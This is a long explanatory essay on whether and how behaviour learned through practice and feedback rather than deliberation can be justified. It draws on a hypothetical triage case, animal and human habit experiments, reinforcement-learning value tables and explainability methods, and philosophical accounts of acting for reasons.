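# Justifying behaviour that was learned rather than deliberated

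## Reasons, deliberation and learned behaviour: what is being asked

The justification of learned behaviour is a problem in ethics and the philosophy of action. The problem is what would count as a good answer when someone demands a justification for an act that came from practice and feedback, without the agent weighing reasons at the time. Such acts are common. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) cite William James's guess that at least 99% of what people do is automatic and habitual. They remark that habit would still pervade human agency if James had been wrong by half. Computer programs that learn from feedback now raise the same problem.

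The triage case is an invented example. A woman comes into an emergency department with stomach pain and waits. Forty minutes later a man comes in complaining of indigestion. The triage nurse, who has done the job for twenty years, glances up and sends him through first, without comparing the two patients or weighing arguments for either. The man just looks like the one who should go. Now suppose the two had gone to a different hospital, where a computer model sets the order. Its developers trained it by having it rank patients, scoring the rankings by how those patients fared, and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring rankings more likely. Nobody wrote a rule about indigestion. The model also puts the man first. He turns out to be having a heart attack. The woman, who spends two more hours in pain, asks why he went ahead of her.

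### Three kinds of reason

Her "why" has more than one kind of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes between whether a reason favours an act, what motivated the agent, and what explains the act.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent noticed it. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts. The man's heart attack was a reason to send him through from the moment he walked in, before anyone had looked at him. Normative reasons can conflict. The woman's pain and her forty-minute wait both counted in favour of taking her first. Philosophers call such reasons pro tanto, meaning that each counts to some extent but a stronger one can defeat it.

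A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acted on. If the nurse saw that the man's skin was grey and damp, and counted that in favour of sending him first, his grey, damp skin was the nurse's motivating reason. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the agent acted, including facts the agent never considered.

The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so no normative reason supports the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello. The fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains the killing, and so does the fact that he is jealous, though he does not see his jealousy as a reason to kill her.

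Small changes to the triage case separate the same kinds of reason. If the nurse recognises the man as a colleague's father and waves him through as a favour, the heart attack still supports the act, but it is not the reason the nurse acted on. If the man has only indigestion, but the nurse sees the sweat and takes it for a heart attack, the nurse has a motivating reason, but there is no heart attack to make it a good one. In a third version, a grey-faced man died in the waiting room during the nurse's shift years ago, and the nurse has been quick with men who look like him ever since. That death helps to explain today's choice, but it is not a motivating reason, because the nurse never thinks of it, and by itself it is no reason to put this man ahead of this woman.

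The same fact can be a reason of all three kinds. A nurse who recognised the heart attack and acted on it could cite a single fact in answer to all three questions. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy similarly holds that normative and motivating reasons are one notion of a reason put to two uses.

The training data, the scoring, the numbers set by training and the details a clerk typed in are all explanatory reasons why the model ranked the man first. The normative reason is the same as before, because his heart attack is a fact about him regardless of who or what ranked him. It is much harder to say whether the model acted in the light of anything. The answer isn't obvious for the nurse either in the original case, where the nurse only glanced up.

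### Three questions about justification

The word "justification" is equally ambiguous. It can refer to the act, to the agent, or to what someone can say to the person affected, and an answer about one of these does not settle the others.

Whether good reasons supported the act depends only on normative reasons. In the original triage case, good reasons did support it if a heart attack outweighs stomach pain and an earlier arrival. The answer is the same for the nurse and the model.

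Whether the agent was justified in doing it is a different question, though philosophers disagree about how different it is. The encyclopedia discusses a host who serves guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. The poison is a conclusive reason not to serve it. Perspectivists, who hold that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent knows and believes, say that the host may still be justified in serving it. Objectivists reply that serving the cake was wrong whatever the host believed, and that innocent ignorance at most clears the host of blame. They can draw on J. L. Austin's distinction between a justification, which aims to show that the act was right, and an excuse, which concedes that it was wrong but claims that the agent should not bear the full blame.

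The encyclopedia then reverses the case. Suppose the guests were psychopaths bent on killing the host's family. Poisoning them might then have been right, but whether the host was justified would still depend on whether the host knew about the plot and acted on that knowledge. So an agent can do what good reasons support and still not be justified, because those reasons did not guide the action. The nurse who waves through a colleague's father is in that position. Undeliberated behaviour is hard to justify on this test because justification depends on which considerations guided the agent, and the nurse in the original case cannot point to any weighing that would show it. For the model, we must first settle whether it is the kind of thing that can be justified or blamed at all. If it isn't, the question passes to the people who trained it and the hospital that installed it.

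The woman is asking a different question. She is an affected person, meaning someone who bears the consequences of an act and may ask for its justification. She wants an answer that somebody can give her and that she has some means of judging. The hospital might have an excellent answer but be unable to give it, because the man's heart attack is private. Or the nurse might tell her something soothing but untrue, and she might accept it, but that wouldn't change how well the act is justified.

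### Deliberation and procedural learning

Deliberation is the explicit weighing of considerations for and against an act before doing it. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe the general capacity behind it as one for resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do. That question never came up for the nurse. Deliberation can take as little as two seconds, as when a nurse thinks "he's grey, she's stable, so him first". It can also be absent from a slow choice, as when a nurse spends five minutes on paperwork and then points at someone.

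The nurse relied instead on the results of procedural learning, which is acquiring a way of responding through practice and feedback, without needing to be able to state what one has learned. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Role of the Basal Ganglia in Category Learning*, give the example of riding a bicycle, where how well people can put the knowledge into words has little to do with how they learn the skill. Such learning produces a learned procedure, a stored disposition to respond in a certain way. Kalra (2025), in *Asking the right questions*, calls the product of procedural learning "actionable but non-verbalizable knowledge".

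*A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (Knowlton, Mangels and Squire, 1996) provides the best-known evidence that people can learn in this way without remembering the lessons. The study used a game called the weather prediction task. On each trial, the player sees one, two or three cards from a set of four, each with a different geometric pattern, and predicts rain or sunshine. Then the screen shows the weather. The cards are only partly reliable. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) reports that in the original design, one card went with sun on 75% of its trials and another went with rain on 75%, while each of the two weaker cards went with its more likely outcome on only 57%. A player therefore learns almost nothing from a single trial and needs dozens to pick up the odds.

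An answer counts as correct if it names the weather that usually follows the combination of cards shown, whatever the weather turns out to be on that trial. In the version that Shohamy and colleagues ran, one card appeared on its own in 19 of 200 trials, and sun followed 17 times. "Sun" was the correct answer on all 19, including the two when it rained.

Knowlton and colleagues gave the task to two groups of patients. People with amnesia learned it normally, but their memory of the training session was severely impaired. People with Parkinson's disease, none of whom had dementia, remembered the session but failed to learn the task. The experimenters concluded that two separate learning systems run in parallel in the brain. One supports memory for facts and events. The other, which depends on a region deep in the brain called the neostriatum, gradually builds up associations. De Montpellier,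 Bernhard and colleagues (2025) add in *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* that the people with amnesia showed no deficit during at least the first 50 trials, and that on a questionnaire afterwards they could not recognise the pictures they had been looking at.

Late in the session, one of these patients might answer "sun" to a card that usually goes with sun. The odds are a normative reason for that answer, and the feedback from earlier trials is an explanatory reason. A patient who doesn't remember the session cannot cite that feedback, and may be unable to cite the odds.

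Later work has qualified both halves of the result. Shohamy and colleagues trained 12 people with Parkinson's disease and 14 healthy people of similar age for 200 trials a day on three consecutive days. Both groups improved significantly, though the patients performed worse throughout, so "failed to learn" is too strong when training is long enough. Most of the healthy participants began by relying on single cards and ended by combining them, while most of the patients kept relying on single cards.

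That difference in method exposes a weakness in the task. In the version that Shohamy and colleagues used, a player who answers "rain" whenever one particular card appears, and "sun" otherwise, would score 90%. Anyone can state that rule, so a high score is poor evidence that the player has learned something they can't put into words. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues tested 22 healthy young adults on a modified version and found that most relied first on the strongly predictive cues and only secondarily on the weak ones. They conclude that the overall score cannot show which mental processes a player used. Kalra points out that if people with amnesia can do the task, the procedural system can manage it alone, but it doesn't follow that this system works alone in a healthy brain. Kalra also describes some evidence from healthy people, an experiment in which a distracting second task reduced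 players' explicit knowledge of the cards without making their predictions worse.

For the triage case, the 1996 result is best read as showing that it is possible to acquire a sound way of responding and keep no memory of how. The nurse's memory is intact, so she has probably learned in both ways at once and might well be able to say something true about grey skin and sweat. Forgetting how one learned something is also different from being unable to state the rule. The patients with amnesia had forgotten the training session. A person can forget every lesson and still be able to state the rule, as most people can with multiplication. An experienced nurse may remember particular patients vividly but have no rule to offer.

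### The puzzle

Bermúdez and Felletti trace philosophers' neglect of habit to the ideas that habits are automatic, inflexible and unresponsive to reasons, and that explaining an action means giving the reasons for it. Anyone who accepts both ideas has no reasons to cite in explaining a habitual act, let alone in justifying it. Some habitual acts are indeed unresponsive to reasons. Bermúdez and Felletti repeat a story about Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who got off the plane and marched away in perfect formation. Their drill explains the marching, even though the secrecy of the mission was a strong reason against it. But a person who reaches for a coffee cup out of habit adjusts their grip to the cup every time, and some philosophers now argue that acting from habit can itself be a way of acting for reasons.

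If a justification must cite what the agent weighed, then neither the nurse nor the model has one, and competent people have none for most of what they do in a working day. The nurse's judgment at a glance would be no more justified than a coin toss, even though hardly anyone would want patients triaged by coin toss.

Suppose instead that a justification need not cite what the agent weighed. We then need to say what it must cite. The heart attack supports the act, but it doesn't settle whether the nurse was justified, because it would have favoured the man just as strongly if the nurse had tossed a coin or done a colleague a favour. The nurse might cite twenty years of practice and correction, or a long record of being right, but those are facts about the nurse, and the woman asked about herself and the man. An investigator might look for something in the nurse's brain, or in the model's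 internal numbers, that registered the grey skin and changed the decision. There may be little to find, because one kind of learning, called model-free, stores how good an action has proved without storing what the action leads to. The nurse could also think back and offer an explanation now, but the woman would want to know whether it describes what happened at the desk or whether the nurse has only just thought of it.

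## What trial-and-error learning stores and what it discards

Model-free learning boils an agent's whole experience of an action down to one number. The clearest case is Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to learn from rewards. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. That number, written Q, estimates how much reward the action will lead to, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. After each action, the program corrects the number for that action:

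Q ← Q + α(r + γ·max Q′ − Q)

The arrow means "replace the old number with". The reward just received is r. Q′ stands for the numbers stored for the actions available in the new situation the action has led to, and "max" picks the highest. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. So r + γ·max Q′ is a new estimate of what the action is worth, and subtracting the old estimate, Q, gives the error in Q. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct each time.

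A hypothetical rat learns by this formula and presses a lever for food worth 2. Nothing comes after the food, so max Q′ is 0. The stored value of pressing starts at 0, and α is 0.5. The first press raises the value to 0 + 0.5(2 − 0) = 1, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.75. Then the rat eats the same food in another cage, falls ill and no longer wants it. The stored value of pressing is still 1.75, because the formula updates an action's value only when the rat takes that action. If the rat presses again and gets the unwanted food, now worth 0, the value falls to 1.75 + 0.5(0 − 1.75) = 0.875. Pressing still ranks above any action with a value of 0.

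Model-based choice uses predictions instead. A model-based chooser stores what each action leads to and, separately, how much each result is worth. It works out the value of an action only when it has to choose. If one press is enough to teach it that the lever brings food, the two methods compare like this:

| Point in the example | Model-free value of pressing | Model-based value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
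| After the first press | 1 | 2 |
| After the second press | 1.5 | 2 |
| After the third press | 1.75 | 2 |
| Food now worthless, no press since | 1.75 | 0 |
| After one more press | 0.875 | 0 |

Nothing in the number 1.75 refers to food. If the rat had earned water worth 2, the number would be the same.

When a reward takes several steps to reach, the stored value depends on it even less directly. Suppose the rat has to press the lever and then put its head into a food tray, and let γ be 1. On the first trial, pressing the lever produces no reward and the tray's value is still 0, so the lever's value stays at 0. The tray's value then rises to 1. On the second trial, the lever's value rises to 0.5 entirely because of the value stored for the tray, since pressing the lever has never directly produced a reward. Computer scientists call this bootstrapping. It lets a program learn long sequences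 without remembering them, and the program can discard each episode once it has made the correction.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists were arguing about what a rat stores long before anyone wrote this formula. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a bond between a situation and a response, while Edward Tolman held that animals learn which outcome an action brings. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that on Tolman's view, a rat trained to press a lever for food should press less if it no longer wants the food or if the lever no longer delivers it. On Thorndike's view, a change in the rat's appetite should make no difference until the rat has pressed again and experienced the result. Like a Q value, Thorndike's bond leaves out what the response is for, though the two aren't the same thing.

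Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. Next they gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the other food. Finally they let the rats press the lever again, but delivered no food, so that a model-free rat could not learn during the test that pressing now brought something nasty.

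The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats must have stored a link between the lever and that particular food, because a stored value alone could not have produced this result.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual, and call behaviour that follows the current value of its outcome goal-directed. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevented the habit from forming, so the rats pressed less when they no longer wanted the food, however long they had trained. Damage to part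 of the prefrontal cortex made even briefly trained rats keep pressing for unwanted food.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs both kinds of learning at once. One system stores, or "caches", values, and the other searches a tree of possible futures. For each action, the brain uses whichever system's estimate is more certain at the time. Early in training, it uses tree search, which makes better use of scarce experience because a single new fact changes the value of every action that leads to it. But each further step of search adds error, whereas looking up a cached value adds almost none. After long training, the brain therefore uses the cached value for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but still uses tree search for going to the tray, which is one step away. If the rat has two levers, it has less experience of each, and the brain continues to use tree search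 for both.

Their simulations reproduced this pattern, which matches the animal data, though there is little evidence about the tray. In their account, a habit is sensible because the cached value is usually right and always takes little computation to use, although it doesn't adjust when the outcome changes.

More recent animal data show that long practice does not always create a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 had been enough to create a habit in other procedures. The result depended on how predictable the food was. Rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit, and rats that could earn it during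 only half of the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain.

Bouton also reports that a habit need not be permanent. Moving the rat to a different box, or giving it food unexpectedly, can make its pressing sensitive to the outcome again. So the rat still knew what the lever was for, but this knowledge did not guide its pressing while the habit was in control.

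### The search for the same effect in people

This change has been hard to find in people. By 2018 only one published experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) that five further attempts to show this had failed.

In the first attempt, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. Some had two practice trials for each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that wrist would get no more shocks. On average, the students responded 74% less to that wrist's signal and 2% less to the other wrist's signal. The extra practice made no significant difference. Habit also didn't increase steadily with training in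 a version that used unpleasant noises instead of shocks and up to 96 trials per signal, or in a computer game in which a "stock market crash" made some of the coins worthless.

The last two attempts closely followed the design of the 2009 experiment. People pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate as much as they wanted of one. In New York, participants who trained for one day averaged 1,897 presses, and those who trained for three days averaged 8,642. In Amsterdam the averages were 2,105 and 11,407. In both cities the two groups were about equally good at directing their presses towards the snack they still wanted.

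De Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into null results. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit. In every experiment, they also found that participants did some pressing for unwanted outcomes, but this didn't increase with practice. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* acknowledges that the effect of long training isn't perfectly reliable in animals either.

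Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of training. But most of their participants hardly adjusted their pressing, even after a single day of practice. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits so fast that further practice adds nothing.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people simply still wanted the snack, since someone who is full may be happy to earn sweets for later. They therefore replaced the food with money and made one of the two outcomes lose the player money. Of 107 students, 71 changed their pressing sharply and 36 changed it less. The 36 also rated the losing outcome as more pleasant than the other 71 did, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions. How well the devaluation had worked on a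 person correlated only modestly (0.32) with how much their pressing changed, but the team found a related pattern when they reanalysed data from the two earlier studies. Someone who keeps pressing for an apparently worthless outcome may therefore still know what the press is for.

Other tests of habit have had mixed results. One reverses the link between action and outcome, so that responding prevents the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that this test is no better than devaluation at detecting habits. Time pressure has worked better. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press a different key for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000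 trials over four days and another for about 40 trials. Everyone then learned that two of the keys had swapped. The group with more practice pressed the old key more often when they had to answer quickly, but the two groups did equally well when they had more than 600 milliseconds. In a different task, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found that heavy practice biased responses made after about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

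These experiments show that practice leaves a fast link from a cue to a response, which people can usually override if they have a moment. They don't show that people keep working for something they no longer want. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) point out that Hardwick's task changes the correct key but doesn't make anything less valuable. They gave two groups the same six days of training and the same time limits, then tested one group with devaluation and the other with swapped responses, and the two tests gave different results.

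Some evidence also suggests that human habits may not be cached values at all. De Wit and colleagues cite studies that used a separate choice task to estimate how much each person relied on model-based and model-free learning. The model-based estimate predicted how well people adjusted when an outcome was devalued, but the model-free estimate did not.

The triage nurse's quick decisions are therefore poor evidence that she has lost track of what they are for. A practised person can respond to a cue within half a second and still know what the response is meant to achieve. Hardwick's experiments are limited evidence for this, though, because the longest training lasted 20 days and the nurse has been doing her job for 20 years.

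### Why a value does not reveal an aim

Anyone with access to a computer program can read the table it has learned, rather than infer what it has stored from its behaviour. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) offered a short proof that such a table can't, in general, reveal what outcome the program was pursuing when it acted.

Their example is a small decision tree. From the start, the program can go up to an upper fork or down to a lower fork, with no reward for either move. At each fork it can again go up or down. Repeating the first move gives a reward of 2, and switching direction gives 1. With no discounting, the two best routes, up-up and down-down, each give a total reward of 2.

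A fully trained program therefore stores a value of 2 both for going up from the start and for going down. Someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 can't tell which of the two endings the program is heading for. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can reliably recover the expected outcome from the values, and that the information has to come from records made during training.

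The proof supports a narrower conclusion, because it depends on a tie. If the top ending gave a reward of 3, the program would go up twice, and anyone with the table and a map of the tree could predict that. Even with the tie, the table shows that a program at the upper fork would go up, so only the first move is in doubt. Someone with a model of the environment and the whole policy, the rule that gives the program's action in every situation, can simulate the program and see where it goes. Van der Waa and colleagues had already based explanations on such simulations in 2018.

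In another respect, the proof's conclusion could be stronger, because a value can be ambiguous even without a tie. A value of 2 might stand for a guaranteed payoff of 2 or for equal chances of 4 and 0. Without a model of the environment, nobody can tell which from the number.

Simulation is also limited, because it predicts what the program will do next, which may differ from the experience that gave the action its value. Suppose that, in the same tree, every value starts at 0, with α at 0.5 and γ at 1. On the first trial, the program goes up and then down, and earns 1. The value of going down at the upper fork is now 0.5, and the value of going up from the start is still 0. On the second trial, the program goes up again, and the value of that first move rises to 0.25. At the upper fork it happens to go up, earns 2, and stores a value of 1 for that move.

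In a simulation of the third trial, the program always takes the action with the highest value, so it goes up twice and earns 2. But it makes the first move because of the stored 0.25, which came entirely from the payoff of 1 at the other ending. So "it went up in order to reach the 2" is a good prediction of where the program will end up but a false explanation of why it preferred the first move.

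### Keeping a record alongside the value

Yau and colleagues propose storing the missing information during training. Next to each value their program keeps a "belief map", written H, which is a table of the situations and actions that the program expects to follow. It updates the map each time it updates the value, with a formula of the same shape:

H ← H + α(1 + γ·H′ − H)

The 1 stands for a table with a 1 in the cell for the action just taken and 0 everywhere else. H′ is the map stored for the next action with the highest value. This formula counts the steps that led to rewards, while the first adds up the rewards themselves.

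In the lever example, the entry for pressing goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three presses. Multiplying these by the reward of 2 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the values the program stored. Yau and colleagues prove that this multiplication always gives the stored values for a table-based program if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the situation and the action. The two tables agree at the start and every update changes both in the same way, so they always agree. In the third trial of the tree example, the map for going up from the start would contain 0.25 for the ending worth 1 and nothing for the ending worth 2, which is the correct history.

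The map would also let a program pass the devaluation test. If the food becomes worthless, the program can multiply 0.875 by the new reward of 0 and get 0 at once, while the stored value stays at 1.75. A learner needs much the same information to respond to a change in the outcome as an observer needs to tell which outcome the value came from.

Yau and colleagues tried the method on a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks"), trying to get close to 21 without going over. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands, when both held cards worth 7 against a dealer showing a 5. The second agent's belief map gave more weight to going over 21 after a hit, which explains why that agent sticks too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so those losses must come from later draws. Simulating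 play with fresh cards dealt at the true odds would show how the agent now plays, but not the skewed sample of hands that led it to play that way.

In another test, a simulated taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The researchers compared the maps for the taxi's two best moves at one point and found two different routes that were equally good. So the ties that the proof depends on occur in practice, at least in small artificial worlds.

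The terms "belief" and "intention", which Yau and colleagues use for what the map shows, are too strong. The program chooses using only the values, so deleting the map would not change its choices. The map records where a value came from, which makes it evidence about explanatory reasons. The guarantee also does not hold for deep neural networks, which start from random numbers instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute a false intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable.

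Another remedy, reward decomposition, splits up the reward instead of the future. In a version that Yau and colleagues describe, published by Juozapaitis and colleagues in 2019, the program receives a separate reward for each kind of good or harm and learns a separate value for each. Suppose the triage model had one value for survival and one for relief from pain. Sending the man first might score 5 for survival and 1 for pain relief, and sending the woman first might score 1 and 4. From the totals of 6 and 5, the woman could learn only that he came out slightly ahead, but with the separate values she could see that the model ranked a better chance of survival above a larger relief of pain, and she could dispute that ranking.

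The separate values still don't show which future events the model's training had linked to him, though a developer could combine the two methods to get both. Developers also have to choose the categories before training starts. If they never gave waiting time its own reward, no later analysis of the values can separate it out.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors, could answer "why" by displaying the rules that had led to its conclusion, because people had written those rules. For learned policies, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead recommend keeping statistics on the agent's history, such as how often it met each situation and what followed. They use these statistics to select short video clips of revealing moments. In a study, people who watched clips of only good or only bad moments formed false expectations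 of how well the agent would perform.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search recordings of an agent for behaviour that fits a description, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finishes in lane 4. In one video game, the researchers noticed that a trained frog sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason. A user could ask for every clip in which it did so while the road ahead was clear. People who used the system to look for faults did better than people who saw a fixed summary. However, the system does not examine the agent's internal workings, so users can find out when the frog hops backwards but have to guess why.

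How much anyone can recover after training therefore depends heavily on what the developers kept. A neural network may hold more than a table of values does, since researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks that learned by model-free methods. If the developers of the triage model kept only the finished network, the hospital could still run it again on the man and the woman, changing one symptom at a time to see when their order flips. But the hospital could not tell which earlier patients had led the model to put people like him first. It also could not tell whether the model had scored highly on those patients because they survived or because they suffered less, since training had already added the two together.

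## Acting for a reason without deliberating

A learned procedure could explain why the nurse called the man in without showing that she had any reason for doing it. Twenty years at the desk may have left her with only a tendency to call in people who look a certain way. His grey skin would then have caused her response as pollen causes a sneeze, without being her reason for it. If she did act for a reason, something other than prior deliberation must distinguish her action from a sneeze.

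### The guidance condition

Many philosophers look for the difference in the agent's own view of what favours the act. One of the best known is Christine Korsgaard, who works in the Kantian tradition. McAninch (2015) calls her requirement the guidance condition: a person acts for a reason only if she recognises some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her to act. Strictly, the condition does not require deliberation. A nurse who hurried because she thought "he's grey, and that's a reason to hurry" would meet it without weighing any reasons against hurrying. But she would need some thought like that, and a nurse who only glanced up may not have had one.

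Korsgaard argues for the condition with an example from Thomas Nagel. Suppose a man has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink and sees a pencil sharpener. A desire and a belief cause his act, but they give him no reason for it. Now suppose he has been conditioned to put the coin in a drinks machine instead. He does the right thing, but on Korsgaard's view he is no more rational than before, because he still hasn't grasped the connection between his thirst and the coin.

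The condition is meant to ensure that the act belongs to the agent, and not merely to something going on inside her. We should praise her for the act or ask her to answer for it only if it is hers. In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein describes someone with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and bolts for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and hearing it causes the running. But the runner never registers that the alarm counts in favour of leaving, so Silverstein attributes the flight to the fear and not to the person. A nurse who is quick with grey-faced men only because one once died on her shift may be in much the same position.

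Peter Railton objected that recognising a reason can happen to a person as blindly as wanting a drink can. If twenty years of practice could instil a response in the nurse, they could also instil the thought "his grey skin is a reason". By Korsgaard's standard, to make that thought her own she would have to recognise a reason for having it, then a reason for that recognition, and so on without end.

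Korsgaard tries to stop the series by saying that some principles are part of what acting is, as moving through water is part of swimming. One is the principle of taking the means to one's ends. Anyone who acts is already following it, so nobody needs a further reason to follow it. McAninch replies with a dilemma. If following the principle means recognising it as a reason, the series goes on. If people can follow it without recognising it as a reason, they can be fully active without such recognition, and Korsgaard has no grounds for requiring it elsewhere.

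A defender could accept the second option and say that principles and reasons work differently. McAninch answers that Korsgaard's worry was about luck, which can affect a person's judgments about whether her reasons fit the principle as well as whether her acts fit her reasons. This seems right, and it removes the main argument for the guidance condition. But it does not explain what is wrong with the panicked runner, and any replacement for the condition still has to explain that.

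### The regress argument

In 2012 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder turned a similar argument against the stronger view that acting for a reason takes deliberation. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people act for a reason only when they have deliberated about the act and are acting on the result.
2. Deliberating is itself something that people do voluntarily.
3. Whatever people do voluntarily, they do for reasons.
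4. So anyone who deliberates must already have deliberated about whether to deliberate.
5. That earlier deliberation was voluntary too, so it needed another one before it, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can get through an endless series of deliberations, so on this supposition nobody ever acts for a reason. But people do, so the supposition is false.

The philosophy blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), in notes on a later book by the same two philosophers, gives some evidence for the second premise. People can choose whether to deliberate. Alcohol impairs deliberation, as it impairs driving, and a boss can order an employee to think through a new procedure. We also blame people for not deliberating, as when someone points a gun and pulls the trigger without considering whether it is loaded.

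An opponent could still reject the third premise by saying that deliberation starts for no reason, when a question strikes someone. Some deliberation does start like that, such as worrying while lying awake. But a nurse who stops to think because two patients look equally ill has a reason for stopping, even though she didn't first weigh up whether to stop. The reply also makes it hard to see how deliberation could be what makes people's acts their own, since on this view it merely happens to them.

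The opponent might instead say that the reasons for an act can come from deliberation long ago. In her first month the nurse may have thought hard about what grey skin means, and today she may be acting on what she decided then. That is a plausible account of many habits, but it can't explain every case, because everybody's first deliberation had no earlier one to draw on. Also, whatever the nurse decided in her first month, she still had to recognise that it applied to this man, and she did so at a glance.

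Another proposal is that an act is done for a reason if the agent would have chosen it had she deliberated. This makes an endless series of deliberations less alarming, since deliberations that never happen take no time. But the proposal can misidentify a person's reason. Had the nurse who waves through a colleague's father as a favour deliberated, she might well have noticed his sweat and sent him through because of it. The sweat still isn't her reason, because what she would have thought had she deliberated doesn't determine what actually moved her.

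A review of *In Praise of Desire*, in which Arpaly and Schroeder restate the regress argument, finds the argument "somewhat inconclusive" and says that opponents still have several defences. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that some responses to reasons come before deliberation. Arpaly and Schroeder also claim that such responses are everywhere, and that deliberation is only a tool, valuable in difficult situations, which people use through the same undeliberated capacities. That is a reasonable inference, since it would be odd if people had this ability and used it only to start deliberating, but it goes beyond what the regress shows. The regress also doesn't show which undeliberated acts are responses to reasons, since the panicked runner didn't deliberate either.

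### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly's best-known example is a boy who acts against his own deliberation. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him, so he decides to report Jim and paddles off to do it. Two armed men hunting for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds that he can't tell them the truth and says "white". Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

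Huck's lie is a lapse on a view that ties a person's reasons to deliberation, or to what the person recognises as a reason, because every reason he could have cited favoured turning Jim in. Arpaly thinks he acted for a very good reason. His time on the raft had taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never put this into words, and he protected Jim because Jim was a person. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, quote Arpaly's general account, on which such acts come from "an awareness, inaccessible at the moment to his deliberation" of what is good about them.

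Squeamishness, which a sceptic might suggest, is a poor explanation of why Huck doesn't hand Jim over. If Huck were merely too squeamish to hand over anybody in person, he should still be able to betray Jim from a distance. Later in the novel he gets that chance. He writes a letter to tell Jim's owner where Jim is, thinks about their time together, and tears it up, although he believes that he will go to hell for it. A sceptic could better explain this by Huck's fondness for one particular friend. To rule that out, we would want to know how Huck treats enslaved people he has never met.

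Huck is fictional, so he can't prove anything about how minds work. But his case shows that it makes sense to ask what an agent's reason was even when the agent would give the wrong answer, and that the agent's other actions are evidence of what the reason was. The nurse is an easier case, because she would presumably be glad to be told that she had responded to the man's grey skin.

### Fluent agency and deviant causes

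Railton extends the same idea from moral crises to everyday competence. A jazz musician improvising a solo, or a basketball player moving through a defence, does not deliberate, isn't conscious of which considerations are affecting what they do, and does not pick them out as reasons. Railton calls this fluent agency and regards it as "agency in a pure form", far from robotically carrying out a routine. On this view, the musician acts for reasons as long as undeliberated mental processes "of the right kind" underlie the playing. These processes must respond aptly to a consideration as such, and aptly express the person's identity or values, even when other interests compete.

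The words "of the right kind" are there because of a problem that Donald Davidson raised for his own theory. Davidson held that people act for a reason when a suitable desire and belief cause the act. In 1973 he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the very movement they give him a reason to make, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call it deviant causation when the right mental states cause the right behaviour in the wrong way.

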